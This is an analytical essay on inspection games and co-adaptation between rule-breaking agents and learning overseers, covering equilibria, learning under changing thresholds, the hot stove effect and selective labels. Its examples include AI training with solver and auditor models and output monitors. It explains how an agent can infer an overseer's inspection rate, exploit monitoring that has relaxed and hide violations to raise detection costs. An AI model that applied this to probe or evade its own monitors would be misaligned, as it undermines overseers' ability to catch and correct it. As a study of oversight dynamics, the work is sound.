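# Co-adaptation between exploring agents and overseers who also learn

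## The inspection game and what changes when both sides must learn it

In co-adaptation between an agent and an overseer, the agent learns by trial which of its actions draw a penalty, while the overseer learns from the agent's conduct and changes what it penalises. This happens between taxpayers and tax authorities, drivers and the police, states and arms inspectors and, more recently, AI models in training and the monitors that check their output. The rule changes while the agent is trying to learn it, partly because of the agent's own probing.

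A firm that reimburses travel expenses might use a program to give every claim a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with the audit office examining all claims above 70. An employee pads a dinner bill, the claim scores 65, and the firm pays. At the end of the quarter, the office samples some paid claims, finds padding among those that scored in the sixties, and lowers its cut-off to 55. The employee is reprimanded for his next padded claim and stops. For the next two quarters, the office examines claims between 55 and 70 and finds only honest ones. It raises the cut-off back to 70 to save time, and eventually the employee or a colleague pads another claim.

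The employee is the *agent*, who acts, gains from some forbidden actions and learns by trial which ones bring a penalty. The audit office is the *overseer*, which inspects, penalises and revises its policy from what it observes; an overseer may be a person, an institution or a program. The cut-off is the *threshold*, the suspicion score (or intensity of an action) above which the overseer flags or penalises. The *forbidden set* is the set of actions that draw a penalty under the overseer's current policy. In the example, padded claims scoring between 55 and 70 enter the forbidden set and later leave it, although the firm's written rule against padding does not change.

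### The game with known payoffs

Game theorists study this conflict with the *inspection game*, in which one player chooses whether to violate a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect, at a cost. Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced such games with Cold War arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes later applications to tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security.

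In the simplest version, the agent either violates or complies, and the overseer either inspects or does not. A lower threshold appears only as a higher inspection rate, because the overseer then examines more of the agent's borderline actions. Kolokoltsov and Yang use a richer version in which each of many inspectees chooses among several levels of crime, with fines proportional to the level, and the inspector sets her budget after observing how common each level is. But two actions per side are enough to show the main difficulty.

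The agent gains g from a violation, but also loses p if the overseer inspects at that moment. The overseer loses k on each inspection and gains r if it catches a violation. From here on, g = 1, p = 4, k = 1 and r = 5.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent: g − p = −3; overseer: r − k = 4 | agent: g = 1; overseer: 0 |
| Agent complies | agent: 0; overseer: −k = −1 | agent: 0; overseer: 0 |

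The game needs two conditions to be interesting: p > g, so that a violation under inspection is worse than compliance, and r > k, so that a catch is worth the effort of inspecting. The reward r can include a loss avoided. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's small example, the overseer gains 1 from a catch and loses 2 when a violation goes unseen. Of these two payoffs, only their difference of 3 affects the decision to inspect, so this overseer behaves exactly like one with k = 1 and r = 4.

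A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If the overseer inspects, the agent's best response is to comply. If the agent complies, the overseer's best response is to stay at home. The agent then does best to violate, which makes inspecting the overseer's best response again. In every cell of the table, therefore, one side would do better by switching. For neither side to gain by switching, both must randomise at particular rates.

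Let x be the *violation rate*, the probability that the agent violates, and y the *inspection rate*, the probability that the overseer inspects. We find these rates by working out when each player would be indifferent between its two actions.

- Violating brings the agent y(g − p) + (1 − y)g = g − yp, and complying brings 0. The two are equal when y = g/p, so y* = 1/4 = 0.25.
- Inspecting brings the overseer x(r − k) − (1 − x)k = xr − k, and not inspecting brings 0. The two are equal when x = k/r, so x* = 1/5 = 0.20.

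The agent would violate every time if the overseer inspected with probability below 0.25, and never if the probability were higher. Similarly, the overseer would never inspect if the agent's violation probability x were below 0.20, and would always inspect if x were higher. The pair (0.20, 0.25) is therefore the only one at which neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, and it is called the *mixed equilibrium*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a more general inspection game whose unique equilibrium also includes some inspection and some non-compliance. When inspecting uses up resources, the overseer does not eliminate violations entirely, because it would then have no reason to keep inspecting.

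In a hundred encounters at this equilibrium, on average, the agent violates 20 times and the overseer inspects 25 times. Five of the inspections catch a violation, 20 find the agent complying, and 15 violations go undetected. The agent gains 1 from each undetected violation and loses 3 each time it is caught, so its total is zero. The overseer gains a net 4 from each violation it catches and loses 1 on each inspection that finds compliance, so its total is also zero. Both would get the same result if the agent never violated and the overseer never inspected.

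### Why the penalty drops out

The equilibrium violation rate, x* = k/r, does not depend on the penalty p. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate from 0.25 to 0.125, but the violation rate stays at 0.20. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) concluded that a heavier criminal penalty changes how often the police enforce the law at equilibrium, but not how often people commit crimes.

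Someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, since the weather does not depend on who goes out. The chance of meeting a police patrol, however, depends on what drivers do, because the police prefer to enforce the law where people break it and to relax where they do not. A driver in a hurry who treats that chance as given commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which a higher fine reduces offending, leaves out how the police respond to offenders.

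Suppose that p rises to 8 while the overseer still inspects a quarter of the time. A violation now brings 1 − 0.25 × 8 = −1, so the agent stops. This is the expected deterrent effect, which Tsebelis grants for the short run. But the overseer loses 1 on each inspection of a compliant agent, so it inspects less. Once its inspection rate falls below 0.125, the agent gains from violating again. Rewards for good conduct, like anything else that makes compliance more attractive, also reduce violations at first, but at equilibrium they reduce only inspections. Changing x* requires changing the overseer's own payoffs. Halving the overseer's loss per inspection to 0.5 lowers the violation rate to 0.10. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the general pattern, in which one side's incentives alter only the other side's behaviour, the "strategic incentive effect".

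The result depends on which payoffs are allowed to change together. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, object that the penalty and the overseer's reward are rarely independent. In their tax game, the authority recovers what a caught evader forfeits, so r = p in the present notation. The equilibrium violation rate is then k/p, and a heavier fine does reduce evasion. With k = 1, raising the fine from 4 to 8 lowers the rate from 0.25 to 0.125. This correction is sound, but it doesn't refute the logic of the paradox, because the fine works here by also rewarding the overseer for inspecting. Where the overseer gains nothing from the penalty, as with a prison sentence, the original result still holds.

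Another objection is that the model should be a repeated game rather than a single encounter, as Bianco argued in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published exchange over the argument. The evidence suggests that he had a point. Tsebelis could cite only indirect support, chiefly a review by Nagin (1978) that found the research on deterrence too weak for any firm conclusion, and failing to find an effect is poor evidence that there is none.

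Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction with 196 subjects in Leipzig, who played a version of the game for money. They played fifteen rounds with a low penalty and fifteen with a high one, in reverse order in half of the sessions. In equilibrium, the crime rate would be 50 per cent under both penalties, and the inspection rate would drop from 83 to 20 per cent. Both rates fell when the penalty was high, and the penalty seemed to affect crime more strongly than inspection. The inspectors cut back as Tsebelis expected, but by much less than the equilibrium required, so crime stayed below its equilibrium level. Rauhut and Junker attributed this to limits on how well people learn and decide. Fifteen rounds are too few to tell whether the inspectors would have adjusted fully with more time.

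### Taking the payoffs away

To play the equilibrium, each side must know the other's payoffs, because the overseer's inspection rate, g/p, depends on what the agent gains and loses, and the agent's violation rate, k/r, depends on the overseer's costs and rewards. Rauhut and Junker doubt that real players know these things about each other, or could calibrate their behaviour so finely if they did. Neither side has a reason of its own to hit the right rate either, because, as Chiarini and Marzano point out, when one player mixes at the equilibrium rate, all of the other's choices have the same expected payoff. For example, violating at a rate of 0.20 keeps the overseer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, but doesn't improve the agent's own payoff.

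The two sides may lack different information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models human oversight when only the human knows how much she values each outcome and only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes. An earlier model, the Oversight Game, gave both sides full information. In Tong's model, the AI can carry out its proposal or ask first, and it sees whether the human chooses to oversee only if it asks. The two players share one reward, so neither is trying to cheat the other. But a player's own action determines what it observes, and this restriction matters just as much between opponents.

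A player who doesn't know the payoffs needs a *learning rule*, a procedure that turns past observations into the next choice. The rule can be very simple. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), a citizen compares her latest payoff with that of another citizen picked at random and, if the other did better, copies him with a probability proportional to the difference. Inspectors copy one another in the same way. No player has to know the payoffs, or even that there is an opponent with interests of its own. How well such a rule works for a player depends on whether the other side is also learning.

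**Only the agent learns.** Suppose the overseer inspects at a constant rate of 0.30. Violations then bring the agent 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.2 on average, and any sensible learning rule will eventually lead it to comply. At a constant rate of 0.20 they bring +0.2, and the agent will end up violating at every opportunity. Either way, the average payoff is fixed, so the agent can estimate it better with experience. Treating the overseer as part of a fixed environment, which is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy when the overseer adapts, is correct here, and a heavier penalty deters violations as Becker thought. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with language-model agents and an audit rate fixed at 0.3. A stricter penalty made the reporting agent more compliant and reduced the share of failed audits to 0.17. This is good evidence of how the agents respond to a given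 audit rate, but it cannot show what would happen if the auditor were free to audit less often after finding few problems.

**Only the overseer learns.** In this case the agent violates at a constant rate, whatever happens to it. A factory inspector looking for faulty castings is in this position, since castings do not adapt to the inspection schedule. If violations occur at a rate of 0.30, an inspection brings 0.30 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 on average, and the overseer learns to inspect every time. At a rate of 0.10 it brings −0.5, and the overseer learns to stop. Von Stengel stresses that an inspector normally finds out about a violation only in a period in which he inspects. An overseer that has stopped inspecting therefore loses its source of data and will not notice if the rate later rises to 0.30.

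Suppose an agent violates in 40 of 100 rounds, an overseer inspects in 10, and both learn from their records. Each correctly concludes that its action has been worthwhile: violations have been worth 1 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.6 each, and inspections 0.40 × 5 − 1 = 1. In the next hundred rounds, the agent therefore violates 60 times and the overseer inspects 50 times. But at an inspection rate of 0.50, a violation is worth 1 − 0.50 × 4 = −1. The agent's estimate of the inspection rate was accurate but out of date. The agent then cuts its violations to 5 in a hundred, while the overseer, responding to the 60 it has just faced, raises its inspections to 80 and loses 0.75 on each.

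Both sides have calculated correctly, and a longer record would not have helped the agent, because it would only have added more rounds from when inspections were rare. Learning from experience usually relies on future data being generated in the same way as past data. When both sides learn, each changes its behavior and so breaks this condition for the other.

AI training can create this two-sided case by design. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to send an answer for closer checking, and training adjusts both. Here, an incentive means only that the training signal makes a behaviour locally more probable, and implies no conscious motive. The equilibrium has the familiar form, with an auditing rate of g/p, the solver's extra gain from a misaligned answer divided by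 the reward it forfeits in an audit. If false alarms carry no penalty of their own, the rate of misaligned answers is k/r. Agarwal and colleagues warn that stronger penalties can deter the solver but also weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. They add that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so learners that start near it are not guaranteed to move towards it.

### Settling, cycling and escalating

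If play may never settle, a common way to judge it is by *regret*, the average payoff a player has lost compared with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose each violation earns the agent 1, less 4 if it is inspected, and the overseer inspected in 20 of the last 100 rounds. An agent that violated every time would have made 100 − 20 × 4 = 20, and one that always complied would have made nothing. If the actual agent violated in 50 rounds and was inspected in 10 of them, it made 50 − 10 × 4 = 10. That is 10 less than the best fixed choice over 100 rounds, so its regret is 0.1 a round. A *no-regret learner* is a player whose average regret approaches zero as the rounds go on. Because regret compares the player only with fixed choices, a no-regret learner's behaviour can keep changing.

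The *time average*, the mean of play over the whole history, can differ from the *last iterate*, which is what the players are doing now. A violation rate that spends half its time at 0.05 and half at 0.35 has a time average of 0.20, the equilibrium value, but is never at 0.20. For very large populations of imitators, Ishikawa and Fontanari prove that the average crime rate over a full cycle is exactly k/r, while the rate itself keeps cycling around that value. An annual report giving only averages would make such a system appear to be at equilibrium.

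How quickly each side adapts also matters. The *leader* is the side whose policy stays fixed long enough for the other to respond to it, and the *follower* is the side that responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Leading can be an advantage, as von Stengel shows for an inspector who can commit to a randomised schedule.

Two learners may *settle*, so that both rates stop changing. Tsebelis thought this the normal result, even for short-sighted players who switch to whatever did better last time. They need not settle at the mixed equilibrium, though. In the simulations of Ishikawa and Fontanari, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance fluctuations eventually wiped out one behaviour or the other in each group. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high and also, oddly, when it was barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at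 intermediate penalties. Ishikawa and Fontanari present this as a solution to Tsebelis's paradox, since the size of the penalty matters again. But the result depends on pure imitation, where crime can't return once the last offender has gone because nobody is left to copy. An agent that explores will try the forbidden action again without an example to copy, so crime can reappear after it has died out.

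The two rates may *cycle*, returning repeatedly to values near earlier ones. Tsebelis writes in one passage that a departure from the equilibrium provokes an "infinite cycle of deviations", which is hard to reconcile with his confidence elsewhere that adaptive players will end up at the equilibrium. For imitators in large populations, the claim about cycling is correct.

The two sides may also *escalate*, in an *arms race* in which both keep increasing their effort or capability. The game as defined can't represent this, because x and y lie between 0 and 1 and so can't keep rising while g, p, k and r are fixed. To escalate, the players must change the payoffs. Suppose the agent learns to hide its violations so well that the inspection cost k doubles from 1 to 2, which raises the equilibrium violation rate from 0.20 to 0.40. The overseer then buys better tools, which bring k back to 1 and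 the rate back to 0.20, and the agent starts work on a new way of hiding. On a chart of violations alone, this looks like one turn of a cycle. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what both sides have spent on concealment and detection.

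## What an agent can learn about a rule that moves

An agent in one of these patterns knows only what it did and whether a penalty followed, and it has to work out from this where the threshold is now.

The employee with the padded dinner bills might start by choosing an intensity, in his case the amount of padding, which determines the claim's suspicion score. He would then wait to see whether a reprimand came, revise his estimate of the cut-off and choose again. If the office examined every claim above its cut-off and always recognised padding, a reprimand at a score of 65 would mean the cut-off was below 65, and a payment would mean it was 65 or higher. He could then find the cut-off on a scale of 100 within seven claims by always trying the middle of the remaining range.

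However, overseers usually check only some of the time, so a missing penalty may mean that the action is allowed or that nobody checked. Suppose the overseer checks any given action with probability 0.25, the equilibrium inspection rate, and penalises it if it lies above the threshold. The overseer never penalises an allowed action, so a single penalty shows that the action is forbidden. But a forbidden action goes unpunished three times in four. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each unpunished try therefore multiplies the odds that the action is forbidden by 0.75. An agent that starts at even odds needs 11 unpunished tries in a row to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

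To choose its next action, the agent only needs to know how often penalties follow a violation, because a violation is worth g − yp whatever the reason for a low y. The reason matters later, if inspections increase, because the agent can then be penalized for an action that had only gone unchecked, but not for one that is allowed.

Even the frequency of penalties takes a long time to learn. An agent needs the outcomes of about 300 violations to distinguish an inspection rate of 0.30 from the break-even rate of 0.25 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard deviations). If it violates the rule in one round out of five, that takes about 1,500 rounds, and few overseers keep the same policy for that long.

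### Old evidence and new

Suppose the overseer inspects at a rate of 0.10 for 100 rounds and then switches to 0.50, while the agent violates in every round. If the agent weights all its rounds equally, then 20 rounds after the change its estimate of the inspection rate has moved 20/120, or 17 per cent, of the way to the new value. It estimates an inspection rate of 0.17 and an average payoff of +0.33 per violation, when it now loses 1 per violation on average. Its estimate reaches the break-even rate only after 60 rounds under the new policy.

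The usual remedy is a *constant step*. After each round, the agent moves its estimate by a fixed fraction, say 0.1, of the distance to the latest observation, which counts as 1 if a penalty came and 0 if none did. The weight of every past round then shrinks by a tenth with each new one. After 20 rounds, this estimate has moved 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, of the way, and it passes the break-even rate in the fifth round. (All of these are average paths. An individual agent will be somewhat luckier or unluckier.)

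While the rule stays fixed, the error of the plain average shrinks towards zero, but the faster constant-step estimate stays noisy because the latest few rounds always get most of the weight. With a step of 0.1, it is about as reliable as a plain average over 19 rounds, however long the agent has been learning.

| Learning rule | Share of the distance covered 20 rounds after the change | Typical error (standard deviation) at a steady rate of 0.25 |
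|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17% | 0.04 after 120 rounds, still shrinking |
| Constant step 0.05 | 64% | 0.07 |
| Constant step 0.1 | 88% | 0.10 |
| Constant step 0.3 | over 99% | 0.18 |

An error of 0.10 is large in this game. If the overseer inspects at a steady rate of 0.20, the agent gains by violating, but the break-even rate is only half a standard deviation above the true rate. The agent's estimate will repeatedly rise above break-even, and the agent will stop violating just because of an unlucky run of inspections.

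The best step size depends on how often the rule changes, so an agent does better with a small step if the rule changes every thousand rounds and a large one if it changes every twenty. When the overseer also learns, the agent can't determine the right step size in advance, because the timing of the changes depends partly on the agent's violations, which in turn depend on the step size it chose.

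### The hot stove effect

The agent in these calculations violated the rule in every round, so it kept getting evidence about the penalties. A more realistic agent stops when the penalties seem to outweigh the benefits of violating. It then gets no new information about penalties, so it can't notice if the overseer relaxes the rule a month later.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They suggested that repeating whatever has succeeded can make people and organisations look averse to risk and change, which observers tend to attribute to character. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that a learner discovers when it has overrated an option, because it keeps choosing it, but not when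 it has underrated one, because it avoids it.

This bias can be strong in the running game. Suppose the overseer inspects at a steady rate of 0.20, so a violation yields +0.2 on average, and the agent keeps violating until its average payoff from violations falls below zero. If the first penalty comes on the first violation, the average is −3. If it comes on the second, the average is −1, and on the third, −1/3. The chance of at least one penalty in three violations is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, so nearly half of such agents permanently stop violating within three tries, even though violating has a positive average payoff. The opposite error is not permanent, because if the overseer inspects at 0.30, an agent with a lucky start keeps violating and later penalties correct its average.

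Occasional exploration helps, but slowly. Suppose the overseer goes back from 0.50 to 0.10, and an agent with a step of 0.1 tries the forbidden action in only one round out of 20. Its estimate takes ten tries, or about 200 rounds, to fall below the break-even rate. The same agent noticed the opposite change in five rounds. Denrell extends the theory to learners of this kind, who choose an option less often when they think it inferior but don't drop it entirely, and their beliefs are biased too.

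An agent that abstains may also lose what it knew. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance makes later judgements more precise, while each rejection returns the stock of information to a baseline. This is a reasonable description of knowledge about a rule that drifts, since last year's experience of the audit office is a poor guide to this year's cut-off. Once an agent has forgotten a bad outcome, it will try again if its baseline belief is optimistic, but not if that belief is pessimistic.

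All this gives the overseer more deterrence than its current inspections would justify. How long the surplus lasts depends on how often agents explore.

### Beliefs that play never tests

An agent and an overseer can settle into stable behavior while one of them is mistaken. Suppose the agent always complies because it believes the overseer inspects half the time. The overseer correctly believes that the agent always complies, so it never inspects. Each is doing the best it can given what it believes, and neither sees anything that would correct the agent's error.

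*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gave such situations their name. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but may be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently. In a *Nash equilibrium*, such as the mixed equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to the other side's actual strategy. The pair with no violations and no inspections is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that knew the true inspection rate would violate the rule.

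The error lasts only if compliant agents can't see how often the overseer looks. This is true of the expense claims, because an honest claimant doesn't learn whether the office examined his claim, but not of a police car at the roadside, which every driver can see. Exploration can also correct the error. If the agent tries a violation now and then and revises its estimate with a step of 0.1, seven unpunished tries bring the estimate from 0.50 to below 0.25, and the arrangement collapses.

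An overseer can also hold untested beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace both self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas's critique to false beliefs about situations that play never reaches. Lucas's critique is that regularities economic policymakers observe under one policy may fail under another. The audit office with the travel expenses made the mistake Lucas warned against if it took two honest quarters under the stricter cut-off as proof that the looser one was safe.

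### Learning the penalty by offending

Many agents don't know the threshold or the size of the penalty until they cross the threshold and are penalized. *Playing without a rulebook* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) asks what enforcement is best when individuals learn the penalty only by committing the crime. Under this assumption, a first penalty also teaches the offender how severe the punishment is.

Suppose an overseer inspects at a rate of 0.30 and the true penalty is 4, but a newcomer who knows the inspection rate thinks the penalty is 2. He values a violation at 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.4, but its true value is −0.2. He will keep violating the rule until he is penalised and learns the true penalty, which takes 3.3 violations on average. Doubling the true penalty to 8 doesn't shorten this, because he learns its size only from the first penalty, which can therefore deter only later violations. Doubling the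 inspection rate halves the average to 1.7, even if he never notices the change.

For first offences, this favours likely penalties over large ones. But someone who receives a token penalty of 0.5 for his first offence will reasonably conclude that every offence carries the same penalty, unless the overseer tells him at the same time what the penalty for the second will be.

The order of penalties matters too. Erev and colleagues (2010) discuss policies under which the enforcer commits to punishing the first violations of a rule, so that rational people prefer not to go first. Such a policy also works on agents that don't reason about it. If an agent follows its average payoff, a penalty on the first violation leaves that average at −3, and the agent stops. If nine violations go unpunished before the same penalty, the average is +0.6, and the agent continues. So an overseer that can make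 only a few inspections gets more from them by making them early, at least until the agent starts exploring again.

### Two Bayesian learners

Relying on averages is a crude way to learn about an opponent who is also learning, because it assumes that the opponent takes each action with a fixed probability. A more sophisticated agent would form beliefs about the overseer's whole *strategy*, a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history. One such plan is "Examine everything above 70, drop to 55 for two quarters after finding padding, then go back." A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each plan it considers possible (its *prior*), updates these probabilities after every round and plays a best response to its updated beliefs.

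Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two players can learn to predict each other at the same time. The players repeat a game indefinitely, and each knows its own payoffs but need not know the other's. If each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the plan the opponent is actually following, both will eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a *grain of truth*.

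A small initial probability on the overseer's true plan is enough because the total expected error is finite. Suppose the agent initially gives that plan a probability of one in a thousand. By a standard bound on Bayesian forecasts, the expected sum of squared errors in its predicted inspection probabilities is at most ln(1000)/2, or about 3.5, however many rounds there are. The agent's forecast is therefore off by 0.25 or more in at most 55 rounds on average.

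The infinite horizon matters here. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon. The greater difficulty is that the grain of truth itself, which looks like a mild demand for open-mindedness, is very hard to meet in inspection-type conflicts.

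### Why good prediction undoes itself

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) uses *matching pennies* to explain the difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. As in the inspection game, one player wants to match the other's move, and the other wants to avoid a match.

Suppose each player thinks the other has one of three plans: always heads, always tails, or a fair toss every round. Bayesian updating can easily handle all three. But none of them is a best response to this belief, because a player who discovers that the other always shows heads should exploit it. One best response is to watch the opponent's first move and then always play the move that beats it. If both players do this, each follows a plan that the other considered impossible. From the second round on, they repeat the same pair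 of moves, and the same player loses every time. The loser has seen the other play both heads and tails, so the only plan it still considers possible is the fair toss. Since every move does equally well against a fair toss, the loser sees no reason to change.

Nachbar shows that adding adaptive plans to the list doesn't help if the lists are neutral. Roughly, neutral lists treat both players alike, do not depend on the payoffs and include the trivial variants of every plan, such as the same plan with heads and tails exchanged. For any deterministic plan there is a counter-plan that makes it choose the wrong move in every round. Because the lists are neutral, that counter-plan is on the opponent's list. A player able to learn to predict the counter-plan would abandon its own plan, so that plan cannot have been a best response. Randomising doesn't help either, because if a randomised plan is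 a best response then so is every deterministic plan it might produce. If the list is made longer, the best response becomes more complicated than anything on the longer list.

No forecasting method works against every overseer. Whatever rule the agent uses to predict inspections, an overseer could inspect whenever the rule puts the chance of inspection at one half or less, and not inspect otherwise. The forecast would then be off by at least one half in every round.

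Nachbar's theorem applies to any game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better), if the players care little enough about the future. Neither player has such an action in the running game. For matching pennies, the theorem holds however patient the players are. That stronger version does not cover the running game, because complying and not inspecting both offer a safe payoff of 0.

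Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Instead of restricting the players' beliefs or learning rules, they make the players uncertain about each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the players win ice cream cones, milk shakes and bags of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes them.

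The argument carries over to the inspection game when players think only about the present round. The agent randomises only if violating and complying look equally good to it, which requires its forecast of the inspection rate to equal g/p exactly. The forecast depends on a finite record, so it can take only countably many values. If g can lie anywhere in some small interval around 1, the probability that any of those values equals g/p is zero. So in every round, the agent either violates for certain or complies for certain. An overseer that predicts well must foresee which, and will then either inspect for certain or not inspect at all. But no such pair of choices is stable, as the first table showed, so in every round at least one side's forecast must have been badly wrong.

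Foster and Young prove a version for players who also look ahead. They start from a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires mixing and change its payoffs slightly. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict what others will do, and play does not come close to equilibrium. They remark that the theorem holds for a much larger class of games, which would include the running game.

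That extension looks doubtful for patient players in the running game, because the two sides' payoffs don't cancel out, which leaves room for a tacit bargain. Suppose the agent violates in every round and the overseer inspects every eighth round. The agent then averages (7 − 3)/8 = 0.5 a round, and the overseer averages 4/8 = 0.5. Both do better than the 0 they get at the mixed equilibrium. If each expects the other to end the arrangement after any breach, and both care enough about the future, neither gains by breaking it, and each can predict the other perfectly. The arrangement is closer to a licence fee than to ordinary enforcement, and nothing suggests that two learners would find it. But it shows that the impossibility depends on how completely the players' interests conflict.

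### What remains possible

The two negative results differ in strength. Nachbar shows that caution and good reasoning cannot guarantee successful prediction, but says explicitly that prediction need not fail, or even be likely to. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) answers that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every plan on the list. Under this weaker demand, Bayesian learners can reach equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where both sides want their actions to fit together. Coordination games are quite different from one in which an overseer tries to catch an agent that is trying not to be caught.

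Foster and Young's argument also relies on exact optimisation, so their players never randomise when one action is better by even a millionth. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* relaxes this assumption. Its players hold a hypothesis about the opponent, test it frequently against recent behaviour and replace it when it fails. They choose actions that are only nearly the best, so they can randomise when two actions are close in value, and the step about hitting g/p exactly no longer holds. Real agents make mistakes and explore, so they are surely more like these players.

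Both theorems assume that every player sees all of the opponent's moves. An agent that sees only its own penalties has less to go on than those players, who already fail. Foster and Young's result concerns players who learn from observed actions alone, so the agent would be better placed if it had another source of information, such as a published inspection rate that the overseer kept to.

The averages can settle even when each side's predictions fail. Under *fictitious play*, each side assumes that the opponent acts at a fixed rate, estimates that rate by a plain average of past moves, and plays the best response. The assumption is false whenever both sides do this. Yet in games with two actions a side, as Nachbar notes, the frequencies of past play always converge to an equilibrium. Here, that equilibrium is 20 violations and 25 inspections in a hundred rounds. If both sides actually played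 the equilibrium, five of those inspections would catch a violation. Under fictitious play, the number can be quite different, because the moves follow patterns that an outside analyst could spot but the players miss, since they track only averages.

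## How an overseer moves its threshold

An overseer that sets a threshold has to balance two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flag on honest conduct, and a *miss* is a violation that goes unflagged. The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is and on how often violations occur, which the agent controls.

Suppose that the suspicion score is a *log-likelihood ratio*, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence in a case would be under a violation than under honest conduct. A score of 0 means that the evidence fits both equally well, and a score of 2.3 means that it is ten times likelier under a violation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is a violation equal the odds before anyone looked at it, x/(1 − x), times the likelihood ratio. The overseer should flag the case if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Taking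 logarithms gives the best threshold:

threshold = ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) + ln((1 − x) / x)

Statisticians call the violation rate, x, the *base rate*. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first term is −2.303. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the second term is 2.197 and the best threshold is about −0.11, so the overseer flags some cases in which the evidence slightly favours honesty. If the base rate falls to 1 per cent, the second term rises to 4.595 and the threshold to 2.29. The evidence must then be almost ten times as likely under a violation as under honesty before the overseer flags a case.

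The effect on the agent depends on how well the score separates the two kinds of case. Suppose that violations have scores on a bell curve around 2, and honest cases on one around −2, both with a standard deviation of 2. In a thousand cases, this gives:

| | Base rate 10%, threshold −0.11 | Base rate 1%, threshold still −0.11 | Base rate 1%, threshold 2.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 85 of 100 | 8.5 of 10 | 4.4 of 10 |
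| False alarms | 155 | 170 | 16 |
| Total cost of errors | 301 | 185 | 72 |

Once violations have become rare, the overseer's loss is 185 if it keeps the old threshold and 72 if it relaxes it, so relaxing is a sensible response to good information. But relaxing also lowers a violator's risk of detection from 85 to 44 per cent, so compliance eventually makes violations more attractive.

The inspection game in the first section is a special case, in which a false alarm loses the overseer k = 1 and a miss forgoes r − k = 4. At a violation rate of x = 0.20, the two terms of the formula are ln(1/4) and ln 4, which cancel, so the threshold is 0. An overseer without any score must treat every case as scoring 0, so it inspects everyone when x is above 0.20 and nobody when x is below 0.20, as in the first section.

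With the bell-curve score, the equilibrium violation rate falls from 20 per cent to 0.9 per cent with no change in g, p, k or r, because a high score can make a case worth inspecting even when violations are rare. The agent breaks even when its risk of detection is 0.25, which requires a threshold of 3.35, and that threshold is the overseer's best choice at the lower violation rate. The overseer inspects about 6 cases in a thousand instead of 250. These figures assume that the agent cannot change how its violations score.

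### The overseer sees only what it inspects

To use the formula, the overseer needs to know x, but it learns the truth only about the cases it inspects. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels* (a label is the true answer for a case). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a court that wants to predict how defendants behave on release but has no outcomes for those it kept in jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points to an older version in medicine, "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives examples from several fields, including policing, financial auditing and content moderation. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing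 evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system one wants to improve.

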